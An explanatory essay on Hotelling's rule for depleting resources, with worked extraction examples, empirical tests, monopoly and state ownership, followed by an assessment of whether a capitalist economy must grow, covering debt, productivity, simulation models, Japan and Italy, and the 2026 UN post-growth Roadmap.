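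Koopmans's planner kept the discounted benefit of an extra unit the same at every date. Under Hotelling's rule, the discounted value of the last tonne to its buyer, minus the cost of extracting it, is also the same at every date. Future people can't bid for the ore now, but an owner who expects to sell to them has a reason to save some.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1975), in *The Optimal Consumption of Depletable Natural Resources*, prove that a competitive market gives buyers and sellers the greatest total benefit if the interest rate equals the rate at which society should discount future benefits. They measure benefit by what people are willing to pay, so a rich person's wish to heat a swimming pool can count for more than a poor person's need to cook.

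### A worked example

Suppose the owners have 1,000 units that cost nothing to extract, and buyers spend the same total amount every year whatever the price. A price rise of 1% then reduces the quantity they buy by about 1%, which economists call an elasticity of −1. At 4% interest the price rises by 4% a year, so each year's use is the previous year's divided by 1.04. If Q is first-year use, then

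Q(1 + 1/1.04 + 1/1.04² + …) = 1,000.

The series in brackets adds up to 26, so first-year use is about 38.5 units, or 3.8% of the stock. The textbook chapter *Resource Extraction* gives a general formula. For this elasticity, the first-year share is r/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate, so at 2% interest the share is about 2%.

| Year | Use at 4% interest | Stock left | Use at 2% interest | Stock left |
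|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5 | 962 | 19.6 | 980 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 141 | 7.4 | 372 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 2.8 | 138 |

A higher interest rate makes owners sell sooner, but use falls every year at either rate. At 4% the static lifetime stays at 26 years, just as it stayed at 100 for the community that cut its use by 1% a year. The wish for profit therefore doesn't by itself lead anyone to use more of a stock each year.

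Growing demand doesn't have to speed up depletion if owners foresee it. Suppose buyers' spending on the resource will rise by 3% a year. Owners will then save more of it to sell later, so they sell only 9.6 units in the first year instead of 38.5, and about 1% less each year after that.

Sales that keep shrinking but never end are unrealistic. *The Length of Optimal Extraction Programs When Depletion Affects Extraction Costs* (Salant, Eswaran and Lewis, 1980) quotes Solow's remark that this case is "neither believable nor important". Usually buyers switch to a substitute once the price is high enough, and owners plan to sell their last unit as the price reaches that level. Buyers of an essential resource with no substitute can cut back only to the subsistence rate.

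### When owners use a resource too fast

An owner saves a resource only if she expects to profit from it later. Whalers could not expect to profit from sparing a whale, because another crew could kill it. *Resource Extraction* gives this as the reason they hunted too many. Oil companies that pump from the same field have the same problem. If a barrel left in the ground has an even chance of ending up in a neighbour's well, its net price would have to rise by 108% in a year, instead of 4%, to make waiting worthwhile.

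In *When is it Optimal to Exhaust a Resource in a Finite Time?*, Farzin and Akao (2006) study several users who share a resource that grows back. They find that taking it as fast as possible can be the best choice for every user, even though all of them are farsighted and could use it sustainably. Under the same conditions, sustainable use can also be the best choice for every user, so shared access can lead to rapid depletion but does not always do so.

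Insecure ownership has a similar effect. Farzin and Akao show that a constant risk of confiscation works like a higher discount rate. If owners in the example with 4% interest also face a 5% chance each year that a government will seize the whole stock without compensation, they will sell about 8.7% of it in the first year instead of 3.8%. An owner who fears a steep future tax on fossil fuels also has a reason to sell sooner, so announcing a strict climate policy long before it takes effect may speed up extraction in the meantime.

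Insecure ownership can also slow extraction, because companies are reluctant to build an expensive oil platform that a government may seize. The economists Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon found in 2000 that countries with less secure ownership cut down their forests faster but extracted their oil more slowly. Drilling for oil takes far more investment than cutting trees.

Owners also ignore costs that fall on other people. If a tonne of coal costs $60 to mine and does $50 of damage to other people's health, a buyer who values it at $80 will still buy it, although society loses $30. Peyret and Gonand's *Economics of Metals in the Long Run* (2024) reports the criticism that metal prices leave out the high social and environmental costs of mining. When prices omit such costs, owners extract too much in total, as well as too early.

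Finally, owners may discount more than society should. If mining companies have to earn 8% a year for their investors, they will sell 7.4% of the stock in the first year of the example. If society should discount at 2%, that is nearly four times as much as they should sell. Weinstein and Zeckhauser add that owners who dislike risk also sell too soon, because they know today's price but can only guess at later ones.

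### Monopoly

Early twentieth-century conservationists thought monopolies would exhaust resources for a quick profit. According to Weinstein and Zeckhauser, a monopolist may use a resource too fast, too slowly or at the right rate, depending on demand.

When a monopolist sells one more unit, he lowers the price of everything else he sells that year. His marginal revenue is what the extra unit adds to his income after that loss. To earn the most, he sells at a pace that makes marginal revenue, rather than price, rise at the interest rate.

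Suppose there are 90 units in total to sell on two dates about 18 years apart, long enough for money in the bank to double at 4% interest. On each date, the price in dollars is 120 minus the number of units sold on that date.

| | Sold now | Price now | Sold later | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing owners | 70 | $50 | 20 | $100 |
| Monopolist | 50 | $70 | 40 | $80 |

The competing owners sell until the later price is twice the current price. The monopolist's marginal revenue also doubles, from $20 to $40, but his price rises by only 14%. He saves twice as much for the later date as the competing owners do, which is more than would be best for buyers and sellers together.

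This result depends on the shape of demand. If a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage, marginal revenue is a fixed share of the price, so both rise at the same rate and the monopolist sells at the same pace as competing owners. If buyers will become less sensitive to price, he sells too much now because he plans to sell little later at a high price. Weinstein and Zeckhauser think the monopolist will most likely save too much, but only evidence about demand for a particular resource can settle whether he does.

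### How well the rule fits actual prices

The rule implies that if extraction costs stay the same, the price of a mineral should rise faster than inflation. The prices of most minerals haven't done so consistently. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found no overall upward trend in prices or extraction costs from 1870 to 1957, except in forestry, according to *Depletable Resources*, an annotated reading list. In 1982 Margaret Slade found that the prices of many metals and fuels had fallen for decades and then turned upward, but later researchers doubted that the upturn was a lasting trend.

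*Nonrenewable Resource Prices* (Lee, List and Strazicich, 2006) examined eleven resource prices from 1870 to 1990 and found trends interrupted by sudden breaks. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009), the main review of these tests, reports that more of the trends went down than up. Between 2001 and 2007, the price of copper rose by about 26% a year after inflation, much too fast for the rule to explain. Even the long-run trends depend on how economists measure inflation. Peter Svedberg and John Tilton argued that the usual indexes overstate it, and with their correction the real price of copper rose between 1870 and 2000 instead of falling.

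A better test would use the net price, but companies rarely publish their extraction costs. Robert Cairns estimated that scarcity rent was at most 5% of the value of Canadian nickel. Scott Farrow obtained confidential monthly figures from one underground mine and calculated the interest rate its owners seemed to be using. The rate was negative, which contradicts the rule unless he misestimated the mine's costs.

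The most favourable result that Livernois describes comes from timber. Some forests in the American Pacific Northwest are centuries old, so their timber is effectively a fixed stock, and logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut it. The winning bid is close to a direct measure of scarcity rent. Livernois and two colleagues found that these bids fitted the rule with a plausible interest rate of 8.6%. But the bids varied so much that they could also fit other theories.

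Economists have also compared the rule with the prices of whole deposits. If the net price rises at the interest rate, a barrel is worth the same today whenever its owner plans to sell it. A field of a million barrels with a net price of $30 a barrel should therefore sell for $30 million, even if pumping takes decades. Merton Miller and Charles Upton found roughly this relationship in the share prices of American oil and gas companies, but with newer data they found that reserves were worth only about half what the rule predicted. Morris Adelman found the same in sales of oil reserves and called the rule "thoroughly discredited".

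Part of the explanation is that an oil company can't choose how much to sell each year as freely as Hotelling assumed. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling under Pressure*, found that output from existing Texas wells did not respond to the price of oil, while drilling responded strongly. Underground pressure limits how fast a well can produce, and this pressure falls as the oil comes out. The company can, however, choose when to drill, and Anderson and colleagues derive a modified form of Hotelling's rule for that decision.

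Few economists now defend the rule in its original form. Kronenberg (2008) calls the simplest version "clearly refuted by the empirical evidence", and Peyret and Gonand report that tests of the rule have produced no consensus. Livernois concludes that scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far, but he thinks some version of the rule must hold if owners look ahead and try to maximize profit.

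The small rents have two possible explanations, and the price of nickel alone is not enough to decide between them. Known Canadian nickel reserves were about 70 times yearly extraction when Cairns studied them. At 4% interest, $100 received in 70 years is worth about $6 today, so even an owner who looked that far ahead would have little reason to save nickel. The rule therefore predicts small rents for a plentiful mineral. But rents would also be small if owners ignored the future, and Cairns thought that mining companies did not consider scarcity rent when deciding how much to produce.

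### Why extraction has risen

In the worked example, use falls every year, but the world's yearly use of materials has more than tripled since 1970. The example leaves out falling costs, new discoveries and unexpected growth in demand.

Suppose ore sells for $100, of which $90 is the cost of extraction and $10 is scarcity rent. If better machinery reduces the cost by 2% a year while the rent rises by 4%, the price falls to $98.60 after a year and to about $81 after 26 years. It then rises, getting back to $100 in about year 48. Buyers would use more of the ore every year for the first 26 years, even though its owners followed Hotelling's rule throughout. Slade used a model of this kind to explain why prices might fall for decades and then rise.

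Technology has to improve quickly to have this effect, because miners generally use the easiest deposits first. In the Gulf of Mexico, better technology more than made up for the depletion of offshore oil and gas between 1947 and 1998. In another study that Livernois describes, the cost of finding natural gas in the United States rose by 2.7% a year, but would have risen by about 22% a year without new technology.

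Discoveries can suddenly reduce scarcity rent. In 1987 the US Geological Survey estimated at most a 5% chance that the world had as much as 222 billion barrels of oil left to discover and develop. Livernois calculates that the world produced 478 billion barrels over the next two decades and still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. Owners who expected oil to become scarce would have saved too much of it.

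*Optimal Exploration and Price Paths of a Nonrenewable Commodity with Stochastic Discoveries* shows that when discoveries are random, the average price can rise at less than the interest rate while unexplored land remains. Most tests based on past prices would then reject Hotelling's rule even if owners were following a version of it.

Known copper reserves have kept growing despite heavy mining. Peyret and Gonand report that reserves have equalled about 40 years of use throughout the past 120 years. The static lifetime also stays constant in the worked example, but only because use shrinks along with the stock. The growth in copper reserves helps explain why owners haven't behaved as if they were dividing up a fixed stock.

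Rising extraction is therefore weak evidence that private owners deplete minerals too quickly. Damage to health and the climate that producers and buyers don't pay for is much stronger evidence, because it makes coal and oil too cheap whether or not they are running out.

### State ownership and central planning

A socialist planner doesn't have to earn interest for investors, so it could in principle use a stock more slowly than any private owner, but the Soviet Union did not do so with its oil. Under official doctrine, value came from labour, so for decades state enterprises paid little or nothing for the oil and ore they extracted. This had much the same effect as setting the scarcity rent at zero.

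Planners also gave oil managers yearly output targets. A manager who left oil for later risked missing his target and gained nothing from the oil he saved. *Crisis amid Plenty* (1989), Thane Gustafson's history of Soviet energy policy, describes how leaders pushed for quick output from the giant fields of western Siberia and neglected exploration and energy saving. Oil output fell in the mid-1980s despite heavy investment. Soviet whaling fleets also had targets, and they secretly killed around 180,000 more whales than the country reported.

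The Soviet record doesn't show that state ownership always leads to faster depletion. Governments own most of the oil outside the United States and have managed it in very different ways. Saudi Arabia cut its output by about two-thirds between 1980 and 1985 to support the price, much as a monopolist might. Weinstein and Zeckhauser's argument for the market also applies to publicly owned resources if the government charges companies what the resource is worth. If it charges too little, companies will use too much, even if the government has no interest in profit.

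## Whether a capitalist economy must grow

Soviet planners also wanted fast growth, but in principle they could have chosen another goal. Critics of capitalism often argue that a capitalist economy has no such choice. In everyday use, capitalism means an economy in which private owners hold most of the land, factories and other productive property, most people work for wages, and firms buy and sell in markets to make a profit for their owners. Growth is not part of this definition, so anyone who says that capitalism needs growth has to explain which of these features creates the need.

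Some writers define capitalism in terms of growth. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein called a system capitalist only if it gives priority to the endless accumulation of capital. By that definition, an economy that stopped growing for good would no longer be capitalist, but only the label would have to change. The same owners could go on employing the same workers in the same firms.

People also confuse three claims: that capitalism tends to grow, that it becomes unstable when it doesn't, and that it needs to grow forever. Two centuries of rising output are good evidence that it tends to grow. Recessions show the harm done when growth stops unexpectedly, but they are weak evidence about an economy in which nobody expects growth. A firm that borrowed to build a factory, expecting sales to rise 5% a year, is in trouble if they stay flat, but it would not have built the factory if it had expected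 flat sales. Van Eynde, Dillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *What is required for a post-growth model?* that people often confuse a recession with a planned move to an economy without growth. Only the third claim, if true, would put capitalism in direct conflict with a finite planet.

### The argument in premises

The argument that capitalism must fail can be set out like this:

1. A capitalist economy needs its output to keep growing.
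2. Output cannot keep growing unless throughput does.
3. Throughput cannot keep growing forever on a finite planet.
4. So a capitalist economy cannot last forever.

The conclusion follows if "keep growing" means growing by at least some constant percentage a year. If a capitalist economy could function with smaller and smaller increases, it could grow forever without passing a fixed limit.

No other economic system has lasted forever, and an argument that capitalism can't either doesn't show that it will fail this century. As in the example of the Egyptians' possessions, the argument doesn't establish when the limit would be reached.

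The link between output and throughput depends partly on how far decoupling can go. Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, treat this link as a consequence of physics, arguing that the world economy cannot grow continuously because its inputs, including the flow of sunlight, become depleted. But using sunlight does not deplete it, and a cap on energy limits output only if the output people can get from each unit of energy is also limited.

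The argument depends most on its first premise. If it is false, physical limits may stop growth without ending capitalism, since a mill owner can profit from grinding the same amount of flour every year. Critics defend the premise by pointing to growth imperatives. *Growth imperatives* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2019) classifies these by how strongly they coerce and by whether they affect firms, households or states. Who is affected matters because an imperative can force every firm to try to grow without forcing the whole economy to grow.

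### Competition and accumulation

Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that competition forces every capitalist to keep adding to his capital just to preserve it. Suppose ten bakeries each sell 100 loaves a day in a town that eats 1,000. One buys an oven that bakes 200 loaves a day at a lower cost per loaf, and cuts its price. The others have to buy the same oven or close, and the oven pays for itself only if they find more customers. The town still eats 1,000 loaves, so five bakeries survive and five close. Competition forced every owner to try to grow, but the town's total output of bread stayed the same.

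The town's total output will probably rise anyway, because the bakers who lost their jobs will look for other work. If they find it, the town will have as much bread as before plus whatever they now make. This helps explain why capitalist economies tend to grow, but it doesn't show that they would break down without growth.

In *Why Can't We Stop?* (2017), Richters and Siemoneit review alleged growth imperatives and conclude that neither competition, nor the expectation of profit, nor the monetary system forces an economy to grow. Their working paper *The contested concept of growth imperatives* argues that the pressure on firms to invest comes from technological innovation. The bakeries fit this explanation. If nobody had invented a better oven, each owner could have kept her customers by replacing her old oven when it wore out.

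Profit doesn't require growth either, but it does require buyers for what firms produce. Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods a year, beyond what it needs to replace worn-out machines. Workers receive $70 and spend it all. Owners receive $30 and spend $10 on themselves and $20 on additional machines.

If the owners decide they have enough machines and hold on to the $20 without spending it, firms can't sell a fifth of their output, and they will cut production and jobs. If the owners spend the $20 on themselves instead, firms sell everything and profits stay at $30. If they pay it out in higher wages, profits fall to $10. In either of the last two cases, output can stay at $100 indefinitely. Marx described an economy of this kind, in which capitalists consume their whole profit, as "simple reproduction", but he did not think real capitalists would behave that way for long.

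So an economy can have profits without growth, but only if its owners, taken together, stop trying to get richer. This is a stronger objection than the one about competition, because owners usually want their wealth to increase. Some can still get richer in an economy that doesn't grow, as long as others lose or spend an equal amount.

Later Marxists looked for the limit elsewhere. In 1913 Rosa Luxemburg argued that capitalists could not go on selling a growing output to one another and to their own workers. She thought they needed customers outside the capitalist world, so the system would break down once it had absorbed everybody. More recently, the geographer David Harvey has argued that with 3% annual growth, owners of capital have to find profitable uses for a sum of money that doubles about every 23 years. Both arguments are economic, and would apply even if the planet had unlimited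 oil and copper.

### Interest-bearing debt

An economy can pay interest without growing, contrary to the popular argument that it must grow because borrowers have to pay back more than they borrowed. Suppose a baker borrows $100 at 5% and pays $5 in interest each year without repaying the loan. If the lender spends the $5 on bread, the baker gets it back and can use it to pay next year's interest. They can continue like this forever without the baker having to bake more bread each year.

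Now suppose the lender keeps the interest. If there is only $100 in the town, the lender will have all of it after 20 years. The baker can go on paying only if somebody borrows the lender's savings and spends them, so the town's debt grows by 5% a year. If the town's income stays at $200, interest is 2.5% of it at first, about a quarter after 48 years and more than the whole income after 76. To keep that share from rising, income would also have to grow by 5% a year.

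This income is measured in money, however, so it can grow through higher prices instead of higher output. Terry-Doyle and Barrett trace this point to the chemist Frederick Soddy, who argued in 1926 that people can pay the interest on their debts only by producing more goods or by raising prices. With 5% inflation, the town's income in dollars would keep up with its debts even if the baker made the same number of loaves every year. The lender would gain no purchasing power, since $105 next year would buy what $100 buys today. Default would also end the debts without growth in output, but the lender would lose their savings.

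Most lenders spend some of their interest and keep the rest. If the lender spends $4 of the $5, her wealth grows by 1% a year. If she also spends 1% of her wealth each year, as a retired person might, it stays at $100. In general, if interest is i and lenders spend a fraction a of it, their wealth stays constant if they also spend a fraction b of that wealth each year, where

b = i(1 − a).

Lenders who spend 80% of their interest need to draw down 1% of their wealth a year at 5% interest, and 2% at 10% interest. Not every lender has to do this. Young people can save while old people spend their savings, as long as the amounts match.

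Interest by itself therefore doesn't make growth necessary. Like profit, it creates a problem when the people who receive it want to keep adding to their wealth.

### Rising productivity and unemployment

If workers produce 2% more per hour each year and total output stays the same, firms need about 2% fewer hours of work each year. A town that employs 100 people for 40 hours a week would need only 82 of them after ten years and 50 after 35 years. Growth avoids these job losses by giving the other workers something to produce.

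The town could instead keep all 100 people at work and shorten the week to about 33 hours after ten years and 20 hours after 35 years. Working hours in today's rich countries have roughly halved since the late nineteenth century, so workers in capitalist economies have already taken a good part of the gains from rising productivity as free time. But a single firm has little reason to spread work among more people when hiring and training cost money, so a faster reduction in hours would probably need laws or strong unions.

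The town could also move people into work where productivity hardly rises. A nurse can't care for twice as many patients every 35 years without giving worse care. If more people worked in nursing and fewer in factories, average productivity would grow more slowly and the problem would shrink.

Growth does not reliably reduce unemployment. In *The Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth* (2026), the legal scholar Olivier De Schutter reports that the correlation between GDP growth and falling unemployment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has been only 0.34 since 2012, so differences in growth account for about 12% of the variation in unemployment changes. But these economies mostly grow, so we can infer little from this about what would happen if growth stopped everywhere.

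### Taxes, pensions and share prices

De Schutter uses the term "growth dependence" for institutions that make growth seem indispensable. Governments count on growth to bring in more revenue without higher tax rates, and pension systems and financial markets operate on the assumption that it will continue.

Suppose a government spends $40 billion a year in an economy of $100 billion, and an ageing population raises that spending by 1% a year. After 20 years, the government spends about $49 billion a year. That is 33% of GDP if the economy has grown by 2% a year, but 49% if it hasn't grown. The real difference would be smaller, because growth also raises the wages the government pays teachers and nurses. Still, without growth the government has to raise taxes or break promises, and either is likely to lose it votes.

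A government can avoid some of this by taxing different things. De Schutter argues that taxes on wealth and inheritance depend less on growth than taxes on income. Only 24 of 37 OECD countries tax inheritances and gifts, and these taxes typically raise about 0.5% of those countries' tax revenue. The small figure shows that these taxes could be increased, but also how unpopular they are.

Share prices would fall too. Suppose a company pays a dividend of $5 a share and investors want a return of 7%. If they expect the dividend to grow by 2% a year, a share is worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02), or $100. If they expect no growth, it is worth 5/0.07, or about $71. A similar fall across the whole market could wipe out almost 30% of its value, which would hurt pension funds and anyone who had borrowed against shares. Some companies' share prices depend far more on expectations. *The Opposite of Growth Is Not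 Degrowth* (2026), Review of Democracy's review of a book by the political theorist Timothy Mitchell, gives his example of Uber, which the stock market valued at $82 billion in 2019 although it had never made a profit.

But the fall in share prices would happen only once. Afterwards, a buyer who paid $71 would get her 7% from the dividend alone. The damage comes from the change in expectations, which is a reason to end growth gradually if it has to end. None of these mechanisms would make it physically or arithmetically impossible for a capitalist economy to stop growing, but together they give governments strong reasons to keep it growing.

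### Models of a capitalist economy without growth

Since no modern capitalist economy has tried to do without growth for long, economists have built models to find out what would happen. Mathias Binswanger's 2009 model supports the critics. In it, banks add part of the interest they receive to their own capital. That money doesn't return to firms as spending, so firms as a group make losses unless new loans replace it. Binswanger concluded that if growth falls below a certain positive rate, firms go bankrupt and the economy shrinks. The result depends on banks adding to their capital forever. A bank needs more capital when it lends more, but if its lending stays the same, its owners could take the profits as dividends and spend them.

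Tim Jackson and Peter Victor asked in 2015 whether credit creates a growth imperative, and found that an economy with interest-bearing debt could settle into a workable state without growth. In 2016, Louison Cahen-Fourot and Marc Lavoie similarly concluded that interest and profits can both stay positive at zero growth if people spend enough out of their wealth, the condition in the formula above.

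A workable state may still be unstable, so Terry-Doyle and Barrett simulated how an economy behaves from one quarter to the next. Their model is agent-based, meaning it follows many separate households, firms and banks, each with its own rules. Households work, save and shop around for cheap goods. Firms set prices and wages, borrow to invest, and go bankrupt if they run out of money. Banks lend less after losses. The model draws on the economist Hyman Minsky's idea that good times encourage people to borrow more until some of them can't repay.

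Terry-Doyle and Barrett compared average productivity growth of 2% a year with zero, and tested each rate with firms less willing and then more willing to take on debt. They ran each of the four versions 100 times and analysed a century of results from each run. They counted a crisis whenever real GDP growth fell below −3%, and measured its severity by adding up the losses beyond that threshold.

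| Productivity growth | Firms' appetite for debt | Chance of a crisis in a given year | Average severity (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Lower | 0.15% | 0.69 |
| 2% | Higher | 0.46% | 1.08 |
| Zero | Lower | 0.74% | 2.75 |
| Zero | Higher | 0.66% | 2.44 |

Crises were more common and more severe without growth, but crisis years still averaged less than one per century. In ordinary times GDP fluctuated less. Unemployment was lower and steadier, workers received a larger share of income, and firms had less debt relative to GDP. But inflation was higher, a few large firms dominated their markets, and savings were more unequal among households. Terry-Doyle and Barrett conclude that zero growth is viable, though it changes who gains and who loses.

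Part of the difference in crises may come from how they counted them. To pass the −3% mark, growth has to fall five percentage points below its usual rate in an economy that normally grows by 2% a year, but only three points in one that normally doesn't grow. They rejected a simple count of recessions for this reason, but their own threshold has a milder form of the same bias. Barrett's earlier model, in *Stability of zero-growth economics analysed with a Minskyan model* (2017), gave the opposite result, with fewer crises at zero growth. It defined a crisis as a complete breakdown in which total investment turned negative, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

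The encouraging result on unemployment also needs careful interpretation. Growth stops in this model because productivity stops rising, so firms never need fewer workers to make the same amount. The model therefore doesn't cover the case that worries people most, in which machines keep improving while something else, such as a cap on energy, limits output.

Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model leaves out government, foreign trade and the environment. A government could soften crises with public spending, so a real economy might do better than the model. But a single country that stopped growing might do worse, because investors could move their money to places with higher profits. The model also has no natural resources, so it can't show what would happen if growth ended because energy was running short. Firms would then face rising costs as well as flat sales.

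### Japan's slow growth

People who think capitalism can do without growth often point to Japan. Its economy boomed until share and land prices crashed in the early 1990s, and many people describe the decades since as a time of no growth. Japan's GDP in yen, not adjusted for inflation, was about the same in 2016 as in 1997.

But prices were flat or falling for much of that time, so real GDP rose by about 0.8% a year between 1991 and 2019. The population hardly changed, so real GDP per person rose by slightly under 0.8% a year, or a bit more than a fifth in total. Japan was also ageing quickly, which reduced the share of its people who were of working age. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated that output per working-age adult rose by 31.9% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States.

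Japan remained recognisably capitalist throughout. Unemployment never rose much above 5.5% and had fallen to about 2.4% by 2019. This is good evidence that a capitalist economy doesn't need growth of 2% or 3% a year to survive. But Japan's economy did grow, so its experience doesn't show that a capitalist economy can survive without any growth.

Japan's stability also relied on heavy government borrowing to keep up spending. The government's debt rose from well under 100% of GDP in the early 1990s to more than 200%, and it could carry that debt because interest rates were close to zero. Japanese firms could also sell to a world economy that was still growing, and Japanese savers could invest in it. Neither would be possible if growth stopped everywhere.

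Italy came closer to zero growth. Its real output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, and it too kept its private firms, wages and markets. But unemployment rose above 12% in 2014, and many young Italians left to work abroad. The experience of the two countries suggests that capitalism can survive decades of little or no growth, and that how well people live during those decades depends on other things, including how a country shares out its work.

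Neither country fits the simulations very well. Terry-Doyle and Barrett found that inflation was higher without growth, but Japan had almost no inflation. Japan's real GDP also fell by more than 3% in both 2009 and 2020, while a crisis of that size was rare in all four versions of the model. The simulations are therefore more useful for comparing growth with zero growth than for predicting how often a real economy would have a crisis.

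### What critics of growth usually mean

Most serious critics of growth object to compound growth in throughput over the next few decades, and their case doesn't depend on the word "infinite". Common Dreams' *Road Maps for a Finite Planet* (2026) says "We cannot continue to grow on a finite planet", which is a claim about the present. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists three main reasons why post-growth scholars criticise the pursuit of GDP, none of which involves infinity. They think that economic activity is tightly coupled to energy and materials, that extra income does little for well-being once people have what they need, and that growth in rich countries is fading anyway.

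The anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that resource use per dollar can't fall fast enough to make up for growth of 3% a year, and that the world already uses too many resources. He defines degrowth as a planned reduction of energy and resource use, meant to reduce inequality and improve people's lives, and says that shrinking GDP is not itself the aim. He also thinks that capitalism depends on growth, so a capitalist country will not choose such a reduction. Giorgos Kallis agrees that growth is unsustainable, but has argued that growth under socialism would be no better.

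This version is much stronger than the argument about infinite growth because it has a date, and evidence about emissions, forests and materials can support or refute it. But it is now a political claim that capitalist societies won't limit throughput in time, not a claim that private ownership and profit are physically impossible once throughput stops growing.

Herman Daly wanted throughput to stop growing as much as Hickel does, but he proposed keeping private property and markets. The government would limit how much of each resource could be extracted each year and auction the rights to extract it. Firms could make as much profit as they liked within the limit. The American cap on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, is a partial precedent. Power companies could trade permits under the cap, and their emissions fell by more than 90% between 1990 and 2020 while the economy grew. Sulphur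 was an easy case because companies could remove it from the smoke or burn cleaner fuel. A cap on energy or on all materials would affect nearly every firm, and no country has tried one tight enough to stop its economy from growing.

Kevin Carson, who wrote the C4SS reply to Patrick Carroll, argues that the critics are right about GDP as well. He distinguishes use-value (how useful something is) from exchange-value (what it sells for). GDP adds up exchange-values. In a competitive market, he argues, prices mostly reflect the cost of inputs, so making something more efficiently lowers its price and therefore GDP. Knowledge can raise GDP only when patents or copyrights keep prices up. He says most people use "degrowth" to mean an end to growth in both GDP and resource use, not lower living standards.

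Carson is right that Carroll needs to say what he means by value, but Carson's argument about efficiency works only for GDP that isn't adjusted for inflation. If bakers learn to make and sell a $2 loaf for $1 and people still buy 100 loaves, spending on bread falls from $200 to $100. Real GDP doesn't fall, because it counts the loaves at the same price in both years. If people then spend the $100 they saved on haircuts, real GDP rises, even if no baker has a patent.

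Falling prices do make debts harder to repay, a problem that fits his argument better. Debts are fixed in dollars, so a baker who owes $100 has to sell 50 loaves to repay it when bread costs $2, and 100 loaves when it costs $1. If efficiency mainly lowered prices, it could ruin borrowers even while shoppers lived comfortably.

Carson adds that capitalism often grows by turning things that people used to do for themselves into things they have to buy. If two parents stop looking after their own children and pay each other to do it instead, GDP rises by the amount they pay. They use no more energy, and the children get no more care. This weakens the claim, which Carson defends elsewhere in the same essay, that GDP growth always needs more throughput. But it also gives the critics a reason to care less about whether GDP can keep growing, since it could keep rising without making anyone better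 off.

### Proposals for an economy beyond growth

De Schutter's Roadmap is the most prominent recent attempt to plan for an economy without growth. He wrote it as the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert who advises governments. The Roadmap has no legal force. More than 400 people contributed to it over 18 months, and his successor, Elena Diaz Galan, presented it to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 25 June 2026.

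The Roadmap repeats the warning that infinite growth is incompatible with a finite planet, but it relies mainly on other arguments. De Schutter argues that growth has become an unreliable way to reduce poverty, because it creates fewer jobs than it used to and the rich take most of the gains. According to figures he cites, the richest 1% captured 36.7% of the growth in the world's wealth between 1995 and 2025, while the poorer half of humanity captured 1.1%. He also points out that growth rates in OECD countries have more than halved since the 1960s. Governments that count on growth to pay for welfare are therefore taking a risk, even if the planet could support continued growth.

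De Schutter's 80 measures are meant to reduce poverty whether or not the economy grows. As Raja (2026) reported for the Third World Network, they include a public job guarantee, a universal basic income, shorter working hours, taxes on wealth and inheritance, and cancellation of debts that poor countries can't sustain. Several directly address the growth imperatives. Shorter hours and guaranteed jobs would deal with rising productivity, and taxes on wealth would stop some of the accumulation that makes interest a problem. De Schutter accepts that low-income countries, and some middle-income ones, may still need to raise their output to meet people's needs.

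Economists including Thomas Piketty and Joseph Stiglitz publicly supported the Roadmap. Stiglitz had shown in 1974 how technical progress might overcome limited resources. Phil Mullan attacked the plan in spiked's *The dystopia of a world without growth* (2026). He calls it vague about how a post-growth economy would come about, and says its supporters imagine that everyone can be prosperous without more mines, houses, hospitals and factories. The charge of vagueness is unfair, because the Roadmap contains 80 measures, each with an assessment of past experience. His other objection is better, because billions of people still lack good housing and health care, and providing them will take a great deal of steel and cement even if rich countries use less. The Roadmap allows for this by making an exception for poorer countries, but total throughput might then keep rising for some time.

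Otchere (2026) objects from the opposite side in *The UN's 'Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty' cannot survive reality*, sympathising with the aims but doubting that any government will carry them out. Otchere writes that such plans reveal "inviting roads that cannot be taken". De Schutter partly anticipates this objection when he says that many of the measures need international agreement, since wealth may leave a country that taxes it heavily on its own.

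Supporters of post-growth disagree about whether a post-growth economy would still be capitalist. Van Eynde and colleagues use "post-growth" for several visions. Degrowth, as they describe it, calls for replacing the global capitalist system, while Daly's steady-state economics does not. A country could adopt a shorter working week, a job guarantee and higher inheritance taxes and still have private owners, wages, markets and profits. If its economy then stopped growing for decades without mass unemployment or a debt crisis, that would be better evidence against a growth imperative than any of the models.
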